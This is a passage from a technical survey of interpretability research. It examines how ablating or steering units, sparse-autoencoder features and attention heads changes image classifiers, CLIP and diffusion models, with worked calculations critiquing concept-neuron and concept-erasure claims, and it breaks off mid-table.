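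### Adversarial images change the same units

An adversarial image is a photograph with changes too small for a person to see, computed to make a classifier give the wrong label. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort this way until the network labelled it "bedroom". Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in places where the photograph showed none of these.

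They repeated the attack on 1,000 images with various wrong labels as targets. The units whose peak activations changed most were those the ablations had identified as important for the original or target scene. This is partly expected, because an attack has to change the label and these units influence it most. But the attack could also have changed all 512 units slightly, and the experiment suggests it mostly did not.

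### Do selective units matter?

Two years earlier, researchers had disagreed about whether units like these matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by its class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

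Morcos and colleagues then switched off units in three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 data set) and photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. They set the units to zero because setting them to their mean did more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. For ImageNet, switching off selective units did no more harm than switching off others. The researchers concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

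*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result for overall accuracy but also gives accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet scene classifier responded to beds. Switching it off reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy for bedrooms by 15. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy for the "waterfall" scene by 50 points.

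Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it averages over 365 scene classes. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, which is 0.1 points when averaged over all the classes.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, changing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one scene by over 10 points. This measure tends to overstate a unit's effect, because the largest of 365 drops would be above zero even if all the changes in accuracy were random. But chance is unlikely to explain the result for the bed unit. Changing it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, or 46 of the 200 test photographs for that scene, and the scenes with the largest drops are ones where beds matter.

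Zhou and colleagues also switched off several units together, each time adding the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average with five units off, and by more than 40 with ten. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference.

A unit's class selectivity was a good predictor of its largest effect on any one class but a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible. A unit's IoU with a concept also predicted its largest effect, but less strongly, which they attribute to concept units contributing to many classes.

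Class selectivity also differs from matching a concept. A snow unit that is equally active for ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks could have modest class selectivity and still outline snow very well. Morcos and colleagues thought their result might extend to such units, but they did not test it.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation cannot show whether a network has to develop selective units, because it only tests what a trained network uses. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases it made them worse. This is consistent with the bed unit result, since a network might be able to recognise bedrooms without any single unit for beds, even though the one that Zhou and colleagues tested did use such a unit. *On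 the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity seems to matter for learning in the first rounds of training.

### SALVE: weakening a feature in the final layer

The experiments so far switched units off completely. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) changes a classifier gradually, and along a sparse feature instead of a single unit. His main example is ResNet-18, a convolutional network he trained to distinguish ten classes, including churches, golf balls, petrol pumps and chain saws.

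He first trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 512 activations that the network's final layer receives. To find the feature for a class, he averages each feature's activation over the images of that class and takes the one with the largest absolute average. He then edits the final layer. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight with which unit $j$ contributes to the score of class $i$, the edited weight is

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|).$$

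The number $c_j$ is the entry for unit $j$ in the feature's decoder direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. A unit that isn't part of the feature has $c_j = 0$, so its weights don't change. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature.

This edit permanently changes the weights, but because the factor for unit $j$ is the same for every class, it has the same effect as multiplying the unit's activation by that factor. It therefore weakens everything the unit contributes, including its part in other features. Subtracting a decoder direction, as in the tree and door example, removes only the chosen feature.

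Flovik tried the edit on a picture that contained both a church and a golf ball. The network originally labelled the picture "church", but the label changed to "golf ball" when he either weakened the church feature or strengthened the golf ball feature. On the test images, weakening the church feature reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged. Adding a negative multiple of the decoder direction to the activations worked about as well.

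These results are less surprising than they may look, because the SAE sits directly before the final layer and Flovik chose the feature for its activity on images labelled "church". The feature may therefore represent little more than the label. A feature for towers is more informative because it is active for two classes, churches and column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy for churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass. Accuracy for chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw.

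### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik also calculates how far he has to weaken a feature before an image loses all its evidence for a class. Let $x_j$ be the activation of unit $j$. Without the constant offset that the network adds for each class, the score for class $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j.$$

After the edit, the score is

$$z'_i(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j\,\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|c_j|).$$

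As long as $\alpha|c_j|$ is below 1 for every unit, none of the factors has reached zero and the maximum can be left out. Multiplying out each term gives the original score minus a part that grows with $\alpha$:

$$z'_i(\alpha) = z_i - \alpha R_i, \qquad \text{where } R_i = \sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j.$$

$R_i$ measures how quickly the score falls as the edit gets stronger. The critical suppression threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which the score reaches zero:

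$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} = \frac{z_i}{R_i}.$$

The formula applies only to images for which $z_i$ and $R_i$ are both positive.

Suppose that only two units contribute to the score for "church" in a certain image. Unit A contributes +8 and has $|c| = 0.5$. Unit B contributes −2 and has $|c| = 0$, so the edit does not affect it. Then

$$z = 8 - 2 = 6, \qquad R = 0.5 \times 8 + 0 \times (-2) = 4, \qquad \alpha_{\text{crit}} = \frac{6}{4} = 1.5.$$

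At this strength, the factor for unit A is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its contribution shrinks from 8 to 2, which unit B's −2 cancels. If unit B contributed +2 instead, the score could never fall below 2, however strong the edit.

The label usually changes before the original class's score reaches zero, because another class only needs a higher score. If "golf ball" has a score of 3 that comes entirely from unit B, the edit doesn't change that score. The church score falls to 3 at $\alpha = 0.75$, half the critical threshold, and any stronger edit changes the label to "golf ball".

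For ResNet-18, the threshold was close to the strength at which half of a class's images lost their correct label. In a vision transformer (described below), labels changed well before the scores reached zero. The formula was also unreliable there, because for most images some of the factors had already reached zero. A factor can't go below zero, but the simplified formula keeps subtracting, so its estimate is too low. Flovik therefore also finds the threshold by trying many values of $\alpha$.

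The threshold also depends on how the network was trained. When Flovik trained ResNet-18 on batches of 8 to 16 images, he could reduce every class's accuracy to almost zero, but with batches of 64 to 128 he could do so for only some classes. In a version with 100 classes, classes shared features more often (one feature was active for babies, boys and girls), and strong edits did more damage to other classes.

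### Steering CLIP

CLIP is a model that compares images with text. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a description, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify an image, a program compares its vector with those of sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and picks the closest. Researchers can therefore test a steered feature against thousands of words instead of a fixed list of classes.

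CLIP's image network in these experiments is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a vector of 768 numbers and lets the patches exchange information through attention. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features on these vectors. It then set one feature at a time to 150 in every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Values above 150 made no further difference.

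Their steerability score adds up the squared changes in probability over all the words and averages the result over many images. If a feature moves all the probability to one word, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words, the score is about

$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if its score was above 0.10, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over fewer than ten words. In a sample of 12,000 features from one of the last layers, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" feature did this, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

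The remaining 89% of features may have no effect on the output, may work only together with other features, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. A high score also doesn't guarantee a coherent concept, because a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass too.

A similar share of the network's own neurons was steerable, but the features covered many more words. A quarter of the features covered about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons covered about 50. Much of this advantage comes from the size of the feature dictionary, since a quarter of the features is about 12,000 and a quarter of the neurons is only 192. The neurons covered more words per component.

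Joseph and colleagues also switched features off to correct mistakes. In one test, CLIP had to classify celebrities as male or female, and hair colour misled it. The researchers set to zero the features that were more active for blond people. At the best layers, accuracy for the group with the most errors rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. Switching off neurons chosen in the same way raised it to 78.89% at most. The group's reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that it contains 180 photographs and that six more were classified correctly. But accuracy for the group improved at all twelve layers, so the effect is probably real.

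The second test used pictures of water birds and land birds, often on backgrounds that did not match their habitats. Switching off background features raised accuracy for the worst group from 22.4% to 24.6%. Accuracy for that group rose to 36.6% when the researchers accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups, but this is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

The effect was larger for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a wrong word such as "tiger" on a picture and CLIP labels the picture with that word. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features that were active for written words, about 1% of the dictionary. On three sets of such images, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which changes the text input instead, reached 73%, 66% and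 83%. Using both gave 73%, 67% and 88%, so the two methods partly complement each other.

### A new label but no picture

Forcing a unit on in a classifier produces only new scores, whereas forcing door units on in a generator produces a picture that anyone can check for a door. Suppose that a classifier unit matches snow and that forcing it on changes the label from "mountain" to "ski resort". The new label would be the same whether the unit stood for snow, white surfaces or bright light.

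Some researchers therefore connect the classifier to an image generator, which draws a picture that fits the changed activations. For CLIP, they can use UnCLIP, a generator that takes CLIP's image vectors as input. In examples from *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisier pictures than steering features from the paper's own type of SAE. Most classifiers have no matching generator, so researchers have to build the connection themselves.

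### Linking in Style: from a unit to a StyleGAN image

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, connect a ResNet-50 classifier to StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can draw all the classes of ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL computes each image from a list of numbers called a style code, $w$. The researchers generate 5,000 images for each of several classes, run them through the classifier and record the activations $r$ of the 2,048 units in its second-to-last layer. They then fit a linear map that predicts the style code from the activations:

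$$\tilde w = A\,r + b.$$

To visualise a unit, a program takes the activations for one image and raises that unit in steps from its lowest observed value to its highest, drawing an image at each step. Because the map is linear, changing unit $u$ by $\delta$ shifts the style code by $\delta$ times column $u$ of $A$, whatever the image shows. The generator determines what that shift looks like. Changing one unit altered the size of the caps on several kinds of mushroom, and changing others altered the legs, eyes or ears of dogs.

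With so many units, looking at every series of images would take too long. A segmentation program therefore marks nine parts of each dog, and Wehrheim and colleagues compute how concentrated a unit's effect on them is:

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{k}-1}.$$

Here $x$ lists the changes in the $k$ parts, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only the ears change out of nine parts, the ratio $\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2$ is 1 and $s = (3-1)/2 = 1$. If all nine parts change equally, the ratio is 3 and $s = 0$. A few units scored high, but most affected several parts.

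The researchers also ran the new images through the classifier. For some units, changing that unit alone altered the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average. One such unit, which affected colour and snout length, mattered for most of the dog breeds tested but not for border collies.

Pictures do not always show why a label changes. Wehrheim and colleagues also changed many units together to turn one dog breed into another, such as a pug into a chihuahua. The pictures from just before and just after the label changed looked practically identical, even though the probability had jumped.

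The method has so far worked only on generated images, and it does not work for vision transformers. The linear map also has a weakness seen in the earlier experiments on co-occurring units, because it learns which style codes accompany which activations. If a unit responds to long ears, and dogs with long ears in the generated images are often brown, the map may render the unit as long ears and brown fur, even though the unit does not respond to colour.

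### FeatInv: from a feature map to a diffusion image

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. It keeps an existing text-to-image model unchanged and trains an additional network to feed a classifier's last feature maps into that model. For ResNet-50, these maps have 2,048 units with 7 × 7 positions each. The text prompt is the same for every image and names no object, so information about the content has to come from the feature maps. The method also works for a vision transformer.

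To visualise a concept, they split the activations $\phi$ into components $\phi_i$, one for each concept and one for whatever is left over. They then reduce the component of concept $c$ to a quarter:

$$\phi' = \sum_{i\neq c}\phi_i + 0.25\,\phi_c.$$

The diffusion model draws one image from $\phi$ and one from $\phi'$, starting from the same random noise. A program measures the colour difference at each pixel for five such pairs, each with different starting noise, and takes the median, which removes differences that appear in only one or two pairs. For photographs of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds, the three concepts tested mainly changed the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

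Reducing a concept worked better than increasing it. Neukirch and colleagues suspect increased activations exceed anything the additional network received during training, the same problem that large positive values cause in generators.

Reconstructing an image can change the label the classifier gives it, even when no activations are changed. The top label stayed the same in 63% of cases for ResNet-50, 76% for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and 81% for the vision transformer SwinV2.

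### Details that come from the generator

A classifier's last layers discard much of what is in a photograph, so the diffusion model has to make up the rest. Neukirch and colleagues use the same random noise for both images, which ensures that any difference between them results from the changed activations. But the diffusion model may also change things outside the classifier's concept. For example, if someone weakens a snow concept in a picture of a skier, the model may remove the skier along with the snow, because few of its training images showed skiers on bare ground. A viewer could then wrongly conclude that the concept also represents skiers.

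A generator can also fail to show a change. If a researcher turns on a classifier's door unit in the sky region of an image, the label may change, but a generator that does not draw doors in the sky, like the church generator, may still show an ordinary sky.

The researcher can check the new picture by running it through the classifier and comparing its activations with the requested ones. If the snow component has fallen to a quarter and the others are unchanged, the picture at least matches the intervention. If the component for people has fallen too, the generator probably removed the skier. Rendering the same change with a second generator would also help, because details that appear in only one picture are unlikely to come from the classifier.

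## Do diffusion models have neurons that control single concepts?

Researchers have found small sets of weights, neurons and attention heads in diffusion models that add or remove a concept when changed. There is much weaker evidence that any such set is the only part of the model responsible for the concept. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, typically with 50 denoising steps per image.

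### A network that runs many times

A tree unit in a GAN has one feature map per image, so it is switched off only once, whereas a unit in a diffusion model has a new feature map at every step. If an ablation weakens a dog at only one step, the network may draw it again at the next because the prompt still includes a dog. If the ablation continues through all the steps, small effects can add up. An ablation that removed 5% of the remaining dog at each step would leave about 8% of it after 50 steps if nothing restored it.

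The prompt enters the model through cross-attention at every denoising step. The keys and values depend only on the prompt, so they stay the same, while the queries change because they come from the partly denoised image. Switching off a value neuron therefore removes the same number at every step, but the effect on the image depends on the word's attention weights across image positions at that step.

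A researcher can also limit the change to some of the denoising steps. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NeurErase, which switches off value neurons only during the early steps. Early steps are a natural choice for objects because coarse structure settles first. SDErasure, another method in the paper's survey, looks for the steps that matter most for the concept's appearance.

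### Cones: deleting weights to add a subject

*Cones* introduced the term "concept neuron" to this literature, using it to mean a single weight. Liu and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion to draw a particular subject, such as one user's cat, from three to five photographs. They gave the cat an invented name, V\*, to use in prompts, and defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model reconstructs the photographs well from a prompt containing V\*. A second term in the loss covers other cats, so that the model does not turn every cat into this one.

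Their search covers the weights that produce keys and values in the attention layers. For each weight $\theta$, a program computes the gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta$, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Shrinking the weight by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\varepsilon\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Shrinking a weight lowers the loss if the product of the weight and its gradient is positive. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 has a product of 0.2, so shrinking it by 10% lowers the loss by 0.02. With the same gradient, shrinking a weight of −0.4 by 10% would raise the loss by 0.02.

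A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is a large one. The program therefore shrinks the weights in several small steps, recalculates the product at each step and adds up the results. If the sum for a weight exceeds a threshold, the weight counts as a concept neuron, and the program sets it to zero.

This explains why switching off these "concept neurons" makes the cat appear. The original model does not connect V\* with the user's cat. The search selects weights that make the model's predictions match the photographs less closely, so deleting them improves the match. Choosing which weights to delete is a form of training in which each weight is either kept or deleted. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the same weights with full numerical precision, the images looked about equally good.

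One subject required 1.32% of the attention weights on average, and four subjects required 7.01%. Deleting the weights for a cat and those for a wooden pot together let the model draw both in one picture. In one layer, the two sets shared only 2.42% of their weights, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that concepts are well separated.

However, small random sets also overlap little. Two random sets that each contain 1.32% of the weights would share about 0.7% of their combined total. The observed overlap is more than three times as large, assuming that this layer had an average share of concept neurons, so it does not suggest that the two subjects are especially separate in the model.

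A new search for both subjects at once found a set of weights, 53.27% of which were also in the combined set. The two sets worked about equally well, so the model can draw the same two subjects after the deletion of fairly different sets of weights.

### Weights that promote a concept and weights that suppress it

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, use the same product of weight and gradient to look for weights with either effect. They define a score $J$ for how well the model generates a concept, and estimate how much it would fall if they set a group $S$ of weights to zero:

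$$J(\text{original}) - J(\text{edited}) \approx \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

A weight with a positive term promotes the concept, and one with a negative term suppresses it. In a check of the approximation that deleted small random groups of weights 1,000 times, the predicted changes correlated well with the actual ones.

When the goal is to remove a concept, $J$ is the squared difference between the noise the model predicts for the concept's prompt and the noise it predicts for an empty prompt. Deleting the weights with the largest positive terms makes the model respond to "English Springer", a breed of dog, much as it would to an empty prompt. After Nguyen and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the weights, a classifier recognised the breed in 1.4% of 500 generated images, down from 93.8%. The classifier's accuracy on nine other classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%.

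They repeated this for ten classes and compared their method with four others. One of these, *ConceptPrune* (2024), removes neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately. Another, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), does not look for concept-specific neurons. It recalculates the cross-attention matrices so that the model treats the concept's name like another word. Averaged over the ten classes, the classifier's accuracy was as follows:

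| Method | Removed class | Other nine classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Neurons removed by *ConceptPrune* | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| Promoting weights deleted | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Matrices recalculated by UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised, meaning that deleting a small number of weights removes a concept and leaves others unaffected. Their results fit well with the claim that the concept is removed, but "unaffected" is too strong, since the other classes lost seven points on average, and almost 14 when the target was "garbage truck". Removing the style of Rembrandt or Caravaggio could also affect the other, because the two are similar. The researchers themselves suggest that some weights serve several concepts.

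"Localised" here means that the weights are few, though they can lie far apart. Stable Diffusion has a few hundred million weights in its linear layers, so 0.1% is a few hundred thousand. Each row of a weight matrix holds all the weights of one unit, and the program also limits how many it deletes per row. For a unit with 1,280 inputs, the limit is about one weight. The concept therefore disappears after tiny changes to many units throughout the network, and the experiment does not identify any unit that controls English Springers.

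UCE removed the classes almost as well and did less damage to the others, even though it did not search for the weights responsible. This also makes it harder to infer where a model stores a concept from where an edit succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues cite a similar finding in language models, where researchers could change a stored fact by editing layers that causal tests had not linked to it.

To find suppressing weights, Nguyen and colleagues set $J$ to minus the model's loss on five photographs of the concept. Deleting the weights with the most negative terms raised accuracy for cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and for chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. Accuracy on the other classes fell by about three to four points in both cases.

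Because $J$ is minus the loss, a negative term here means the same as a positive product in *Cones*. So the weights that Liu and colleagues call a subject's concept neurons are the kind that Nguyen and colleagues say suppress a concept. Both groups choose deletions that improve the model's fit to a few photographs. The improvement for chain saws may therefore result from this training, and does not prove that the original weights had a specific role in suppressing chain saws. The classifier that judged the results had also already labelled the five photographs correctly.

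### Removing Van Gogh but not dogs

In February 2026, Mansi and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified for a concept were solely responsible for it. Their program measures how strongly a small change to each parameter in the query, key and value matrices would affect the CLIP score, which rates how well the finished image matches the concept's name. It selects parameters whose average absolute gradient is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

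The program found 23 neurons for "Van Gogh", and switching them off removed his style from the example pictures. It also degraded unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. The program found 14 neurons for "dog", but the model could still draw dogs with all of them off.

Mansi and colleagues offer two explanations. They say the Van Gogh neurons may also carry information about other concepts, which would account for the damage. They also argue that information about dogs is spread across the network, and that the 14 neurons hold only part of it.

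The second explanation is plausible, but the selection method could also have contributed to the result. It uses absolute gradients, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that promote dogs from neurons that suppress them. If the 14 neurons included both kinds, their effects may have cancelled out when all of them were off. Setting neurons to zero also has different effects in the three matrices. If all the values in an attention head are zero, the head passes on nothing, but if all the keys are zero, every token gets the same weight and the head passes on an average of the whole prompt, including "dog".

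It is also unclear what 14 and 23 are counts of. The paper defines a concept neuron as one parameter, but a threshold of two standard deviations would normally select far more than 14 out of millions. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with this one, averages the gradients over each attention head before applying the threshold. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, or 384 units if each head's query, key and value matrices are counted separately. It would be unsurprising for the threshold to select 14 or 23 of those.

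If the neurons are parts of heads, the model could still draw dogs after a substantial intervention. If they are single weights, it is not surprising that the model could still draw dogs without 14 of them, and the Van Gogh result would be remarkable. Both results rest on example pictures, so we also don't know how often the ablations succeeded or failed.

Other results from the same study also suggest that concepts share parts of the network. When Mansi and colleagues trained the model to forget dogs without a term to protect other concepts, cats deteriorated too, but mountains and rocks did not. When they removed Van Gogh's style with such a term, a score for other content in the prompts still fell from 0.933 to 0.817. They linked the drop to roses, trees and other natural subjects, which often appear in his paintings.

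The neurons that their program selected also changed after every training step, so their method repeats the search each time.

### Weakening attention heads in order

A cross-attention layer has several heads, which apply the attention formula in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) asked which of the 128 heads matter for 34 broad concepts, such as colour, material and animals.

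A language model listed ten words for each concept, such as "white" for colour. While Stable Diffusion generated 2,100 images in 50 steps each, a program compared every head's queries with the keys of one randomly chosen word per concept. At each step, the concept whose word got the most attention from a head, averaged over the image, received one point for that head. The points for each head therefore total 2,100 × 50 = 105,000. A concept's points from all 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128, form its "head relevance vector".

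This score measures only how well a head matches a concept. To test whether the heads also influence the concept, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights of the prompt's words by −2 at every step, in one head after another. For a prompt that mentioned copper, they started with the heads most relevant to "material", and the look of copper disappeared after they weakened 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, copper remained visible until they had weakened 71.

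A simple calculation helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that all 128 heads contributed equally to the copper and that their contributions added up. A factor of −2 removes a head's contribution and subtracts twice as much from the rest. After $k$ heads, the total would be

$$(128-k) - 2k = 128 - 3k,$$

which reaches zero at about 43 heads in either order. Copper disappeared much sooner in one order and much later in the other, so the heads contribute unequally. The most relevant 11 are still not enough to preserve the copper, because it disappeared in the second test while they and 46 other highly ranked heads were unchanged. Park and colleagues warn that changes in that test are harder to interpret, since the weakened heads may matter for other concepts in the picture.

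The pattern held across 30 to 150 images at each stage. For every concept plotted, weakening the most relevant heads first made the similarity between images and concept words fall faster.

Adjusting the heads can also strengthen a concept. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, for example lavender plants when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the ambiguous word by twice the head's relevance to the desired concept, minus its relevance to the undesired one. The factor is 5 for a head that scores 3 for colour and 1 for plants, and −2 for a head that scores 0.5 and 3. This reduced such errors from 63.0% to 15.9%.

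These results are good evidence that heads have partly specialised roles. But each head contains many units, and "material" covers copper, wood and glass. The experiment therefore shows that a group of heads can control a broad category, but it doesn't show that any head is specific to copper.

### Direction or magnitude?

Sun, Yu and colleagues asked which property of a neuron carries a concept in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (May 2026). They use "neuron" to mean one column of a key or value matrix, which determines how one number in the text representation affects the layer's output. A column is a vector, so it has a magnitude (length) and a direction.

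They changed the matrices in three ways and generated pictures of a cat each time:

| Change to the matrices | Lengths | Directions | Angles between neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by 0.5 | Halved | Same | Same | Almost no effect on the cat |
| Rotate each neuron separately | Same | Changed | Changed | Much worse images |
| Rotate all neurons together by a small amount | Same | Changed | Same | A clearly different cat |

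Two neurons, (3, 4) and (4, −3), show the difference between the rotations. They are at right angles, and rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (3, 4), which are still at right angles. Rotating only the first gives (−4, 3) and (4, −3), which point in opposite directions and cancel if the layer adds them in equal amounts.

Sun and colleagues conclude that concepts depend mainly on the neurons' directions, and that overall image quality depends on the angles between those directions. The shared rotation had a strong effect even though it may have changed the weights less than halving them did. For example, rotating a vector by 10 degrees moves it by about 17% of its length, while halving it moves it by 50%.

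However, halving all the weights leaves the relative sizes of the neurons unchanged. Switching off one neuron would change its size relative to the others, and the experiment does not rule out that this matters. The experiment is also small and covers a single concept, and rotating the whole layer affects every concept that passes through it.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron holds a concept independently. Rotating each neuron separately preserved its length but ruined the images, so much of the information must lie in how the neurons combine. Sun and colleagues' method for removing concepts therefore calculates one rotation for a whole layer.

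### When removing one concept shifts another

If several concepts depend on the same neurons, removing one concept can weaken the others. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that some neurons control general properties such as colour or material. Its method therefore removes selected weights instead of whole neurons.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, measure this coupling directly. Their "neurons" are sparse features, the learned directions introduced in the first section. They subtract the target features from a layer's activations, run the result through the encoder again and record how much each of the other features changes:

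$$\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|z_j - z'_j\bigr|.$$

Here $z_j$ and $z'_j$ are feature $j$'s activations before and after the subtraction. If the target has direction (0.8, 0.6) and activation 5, the program subtracts (4, 3). The activation of a feature that the encoder reads along (1, 0) then falls by 4, while that of a feature read at right angles to the target does not change.

Shi and colleagues protect the most strongly coupled features by subtracting only the part of the target at right angles to them. If (1, 0) is protected, they subtract (0, 3). The protected feature keeps its value, but the target, measured along its own direction, falls by only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 5. A larger multiplier, about 2.8 in this example, can compensate. The more a concept overlaps with the protected features, the larger the change must be.

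The measure $\delta_j$ captures overlap within one layer. It may miss concepts that overlap little there but depend on each other later, when the network combines them into an image.

### Enough to change a concept without being its only location

The same kind of mechanism could explain the results for both Van Gogh and dogs. Suppose that a concept appears when contributions from across the network total more than 10. If Van Gogh's style has a total of 14 and the selected neurons supply 6, switching them off leaves 8, and the style disappears even though most of its support came from elsewhere. Those neurons are necessary for the style but not sufficient, because their 6 alone is below the threshold. If dogs have a total of 40 and their neurons supply 12, switching them off leaves 28, so dogs still appear. The dog neurons therefore contribute to the concept without being necessary for it.

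The strongest claim for very small sets of neurons comes from SNCE, an earlier method that, according to Shi and colleagues, precisely removes a concept by changing one or a few neurons. They compared methods on prompts that often lead to nudity, and a detector found 17 exposed body parts after SNCE, compared with 646 for the original model. This is good evidence that a small change can be enough. Shi and colleagues' own method left 5 when applied to the tenth layer, 17 at the ninth and 24 at the third. Because the edit worked at all three layers, its success at one doesn't show that the concept is located only there.

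Many applications do not require neurons that each control a single concept. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) trains only selected concept neurons when it adds new subjects one after another, so that the model doesn't forget earlier ones. *SCNS*, a 2026 method for the same task, looks for a "minimal yet sufficient" set of neurons. Both methods only need a set that is good enough to train, and other sets might work as well.

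Researchers could test whether a set of weights is the only one that controls a concept by excluding it and searching the remaining weights for another. If a second set also removed the concept from the original model, the first would not be the concept's only location. The 53% overlap between the two solutions in *Cones* suggests that alternative sets are common, at least for adding a subject.

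## Do sparse autoencoder features give better control than raw units?

Sparse features gave better control than neurons in eight of the nine kinds of image edit that Surkov and colleagues tested. They compare less well with a dense direction, a vector that changes nearly all of a layer's units at once. Researchers can calculate one by subtracting the activations for one image from those for another. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single sparse feature achieved 69% to 82% of a dense direction's effect on average, depending on the image generator.

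### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's image network has 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt influences the picture. Each block adds an update to the activation vector at every image position. Surkov and colleagues chose the four blocks whose removal changed example pictures the most and trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each block's updates, so each feature describes something its block contributes.

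Their program turns a feature on by adding its decoder direction to the block's update, and off by subtracting it. The SAEs learned from images that SDXL Turbo made in one step, but their features also worked when the model took four steps, and in SDXL, the slower model it was derived from.

SDXL needs an extra precaution because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

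$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Suppose adding a feature shifts a prediction by $a$. If the program adds the feature in both runs, the shifts cancel inside the brackets and only $a$ remains. If it adds the feature only in the run with the prompt, the total shift is $(1+\omega)a$, or $8.5a$ for $\omega = 7.5$. If it also subtracts the feature in the run without the prompt, the shift grows to $(1+2\omega)a = 16a$. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw with a tiger-texture feature, which had no visible effect when added in both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when added in one run and subtracted in the other.

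### What each block governs

Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and also steered individual features. The four blocks turned out to have different roles:

| Block | What changes in the picture |
|---|---|
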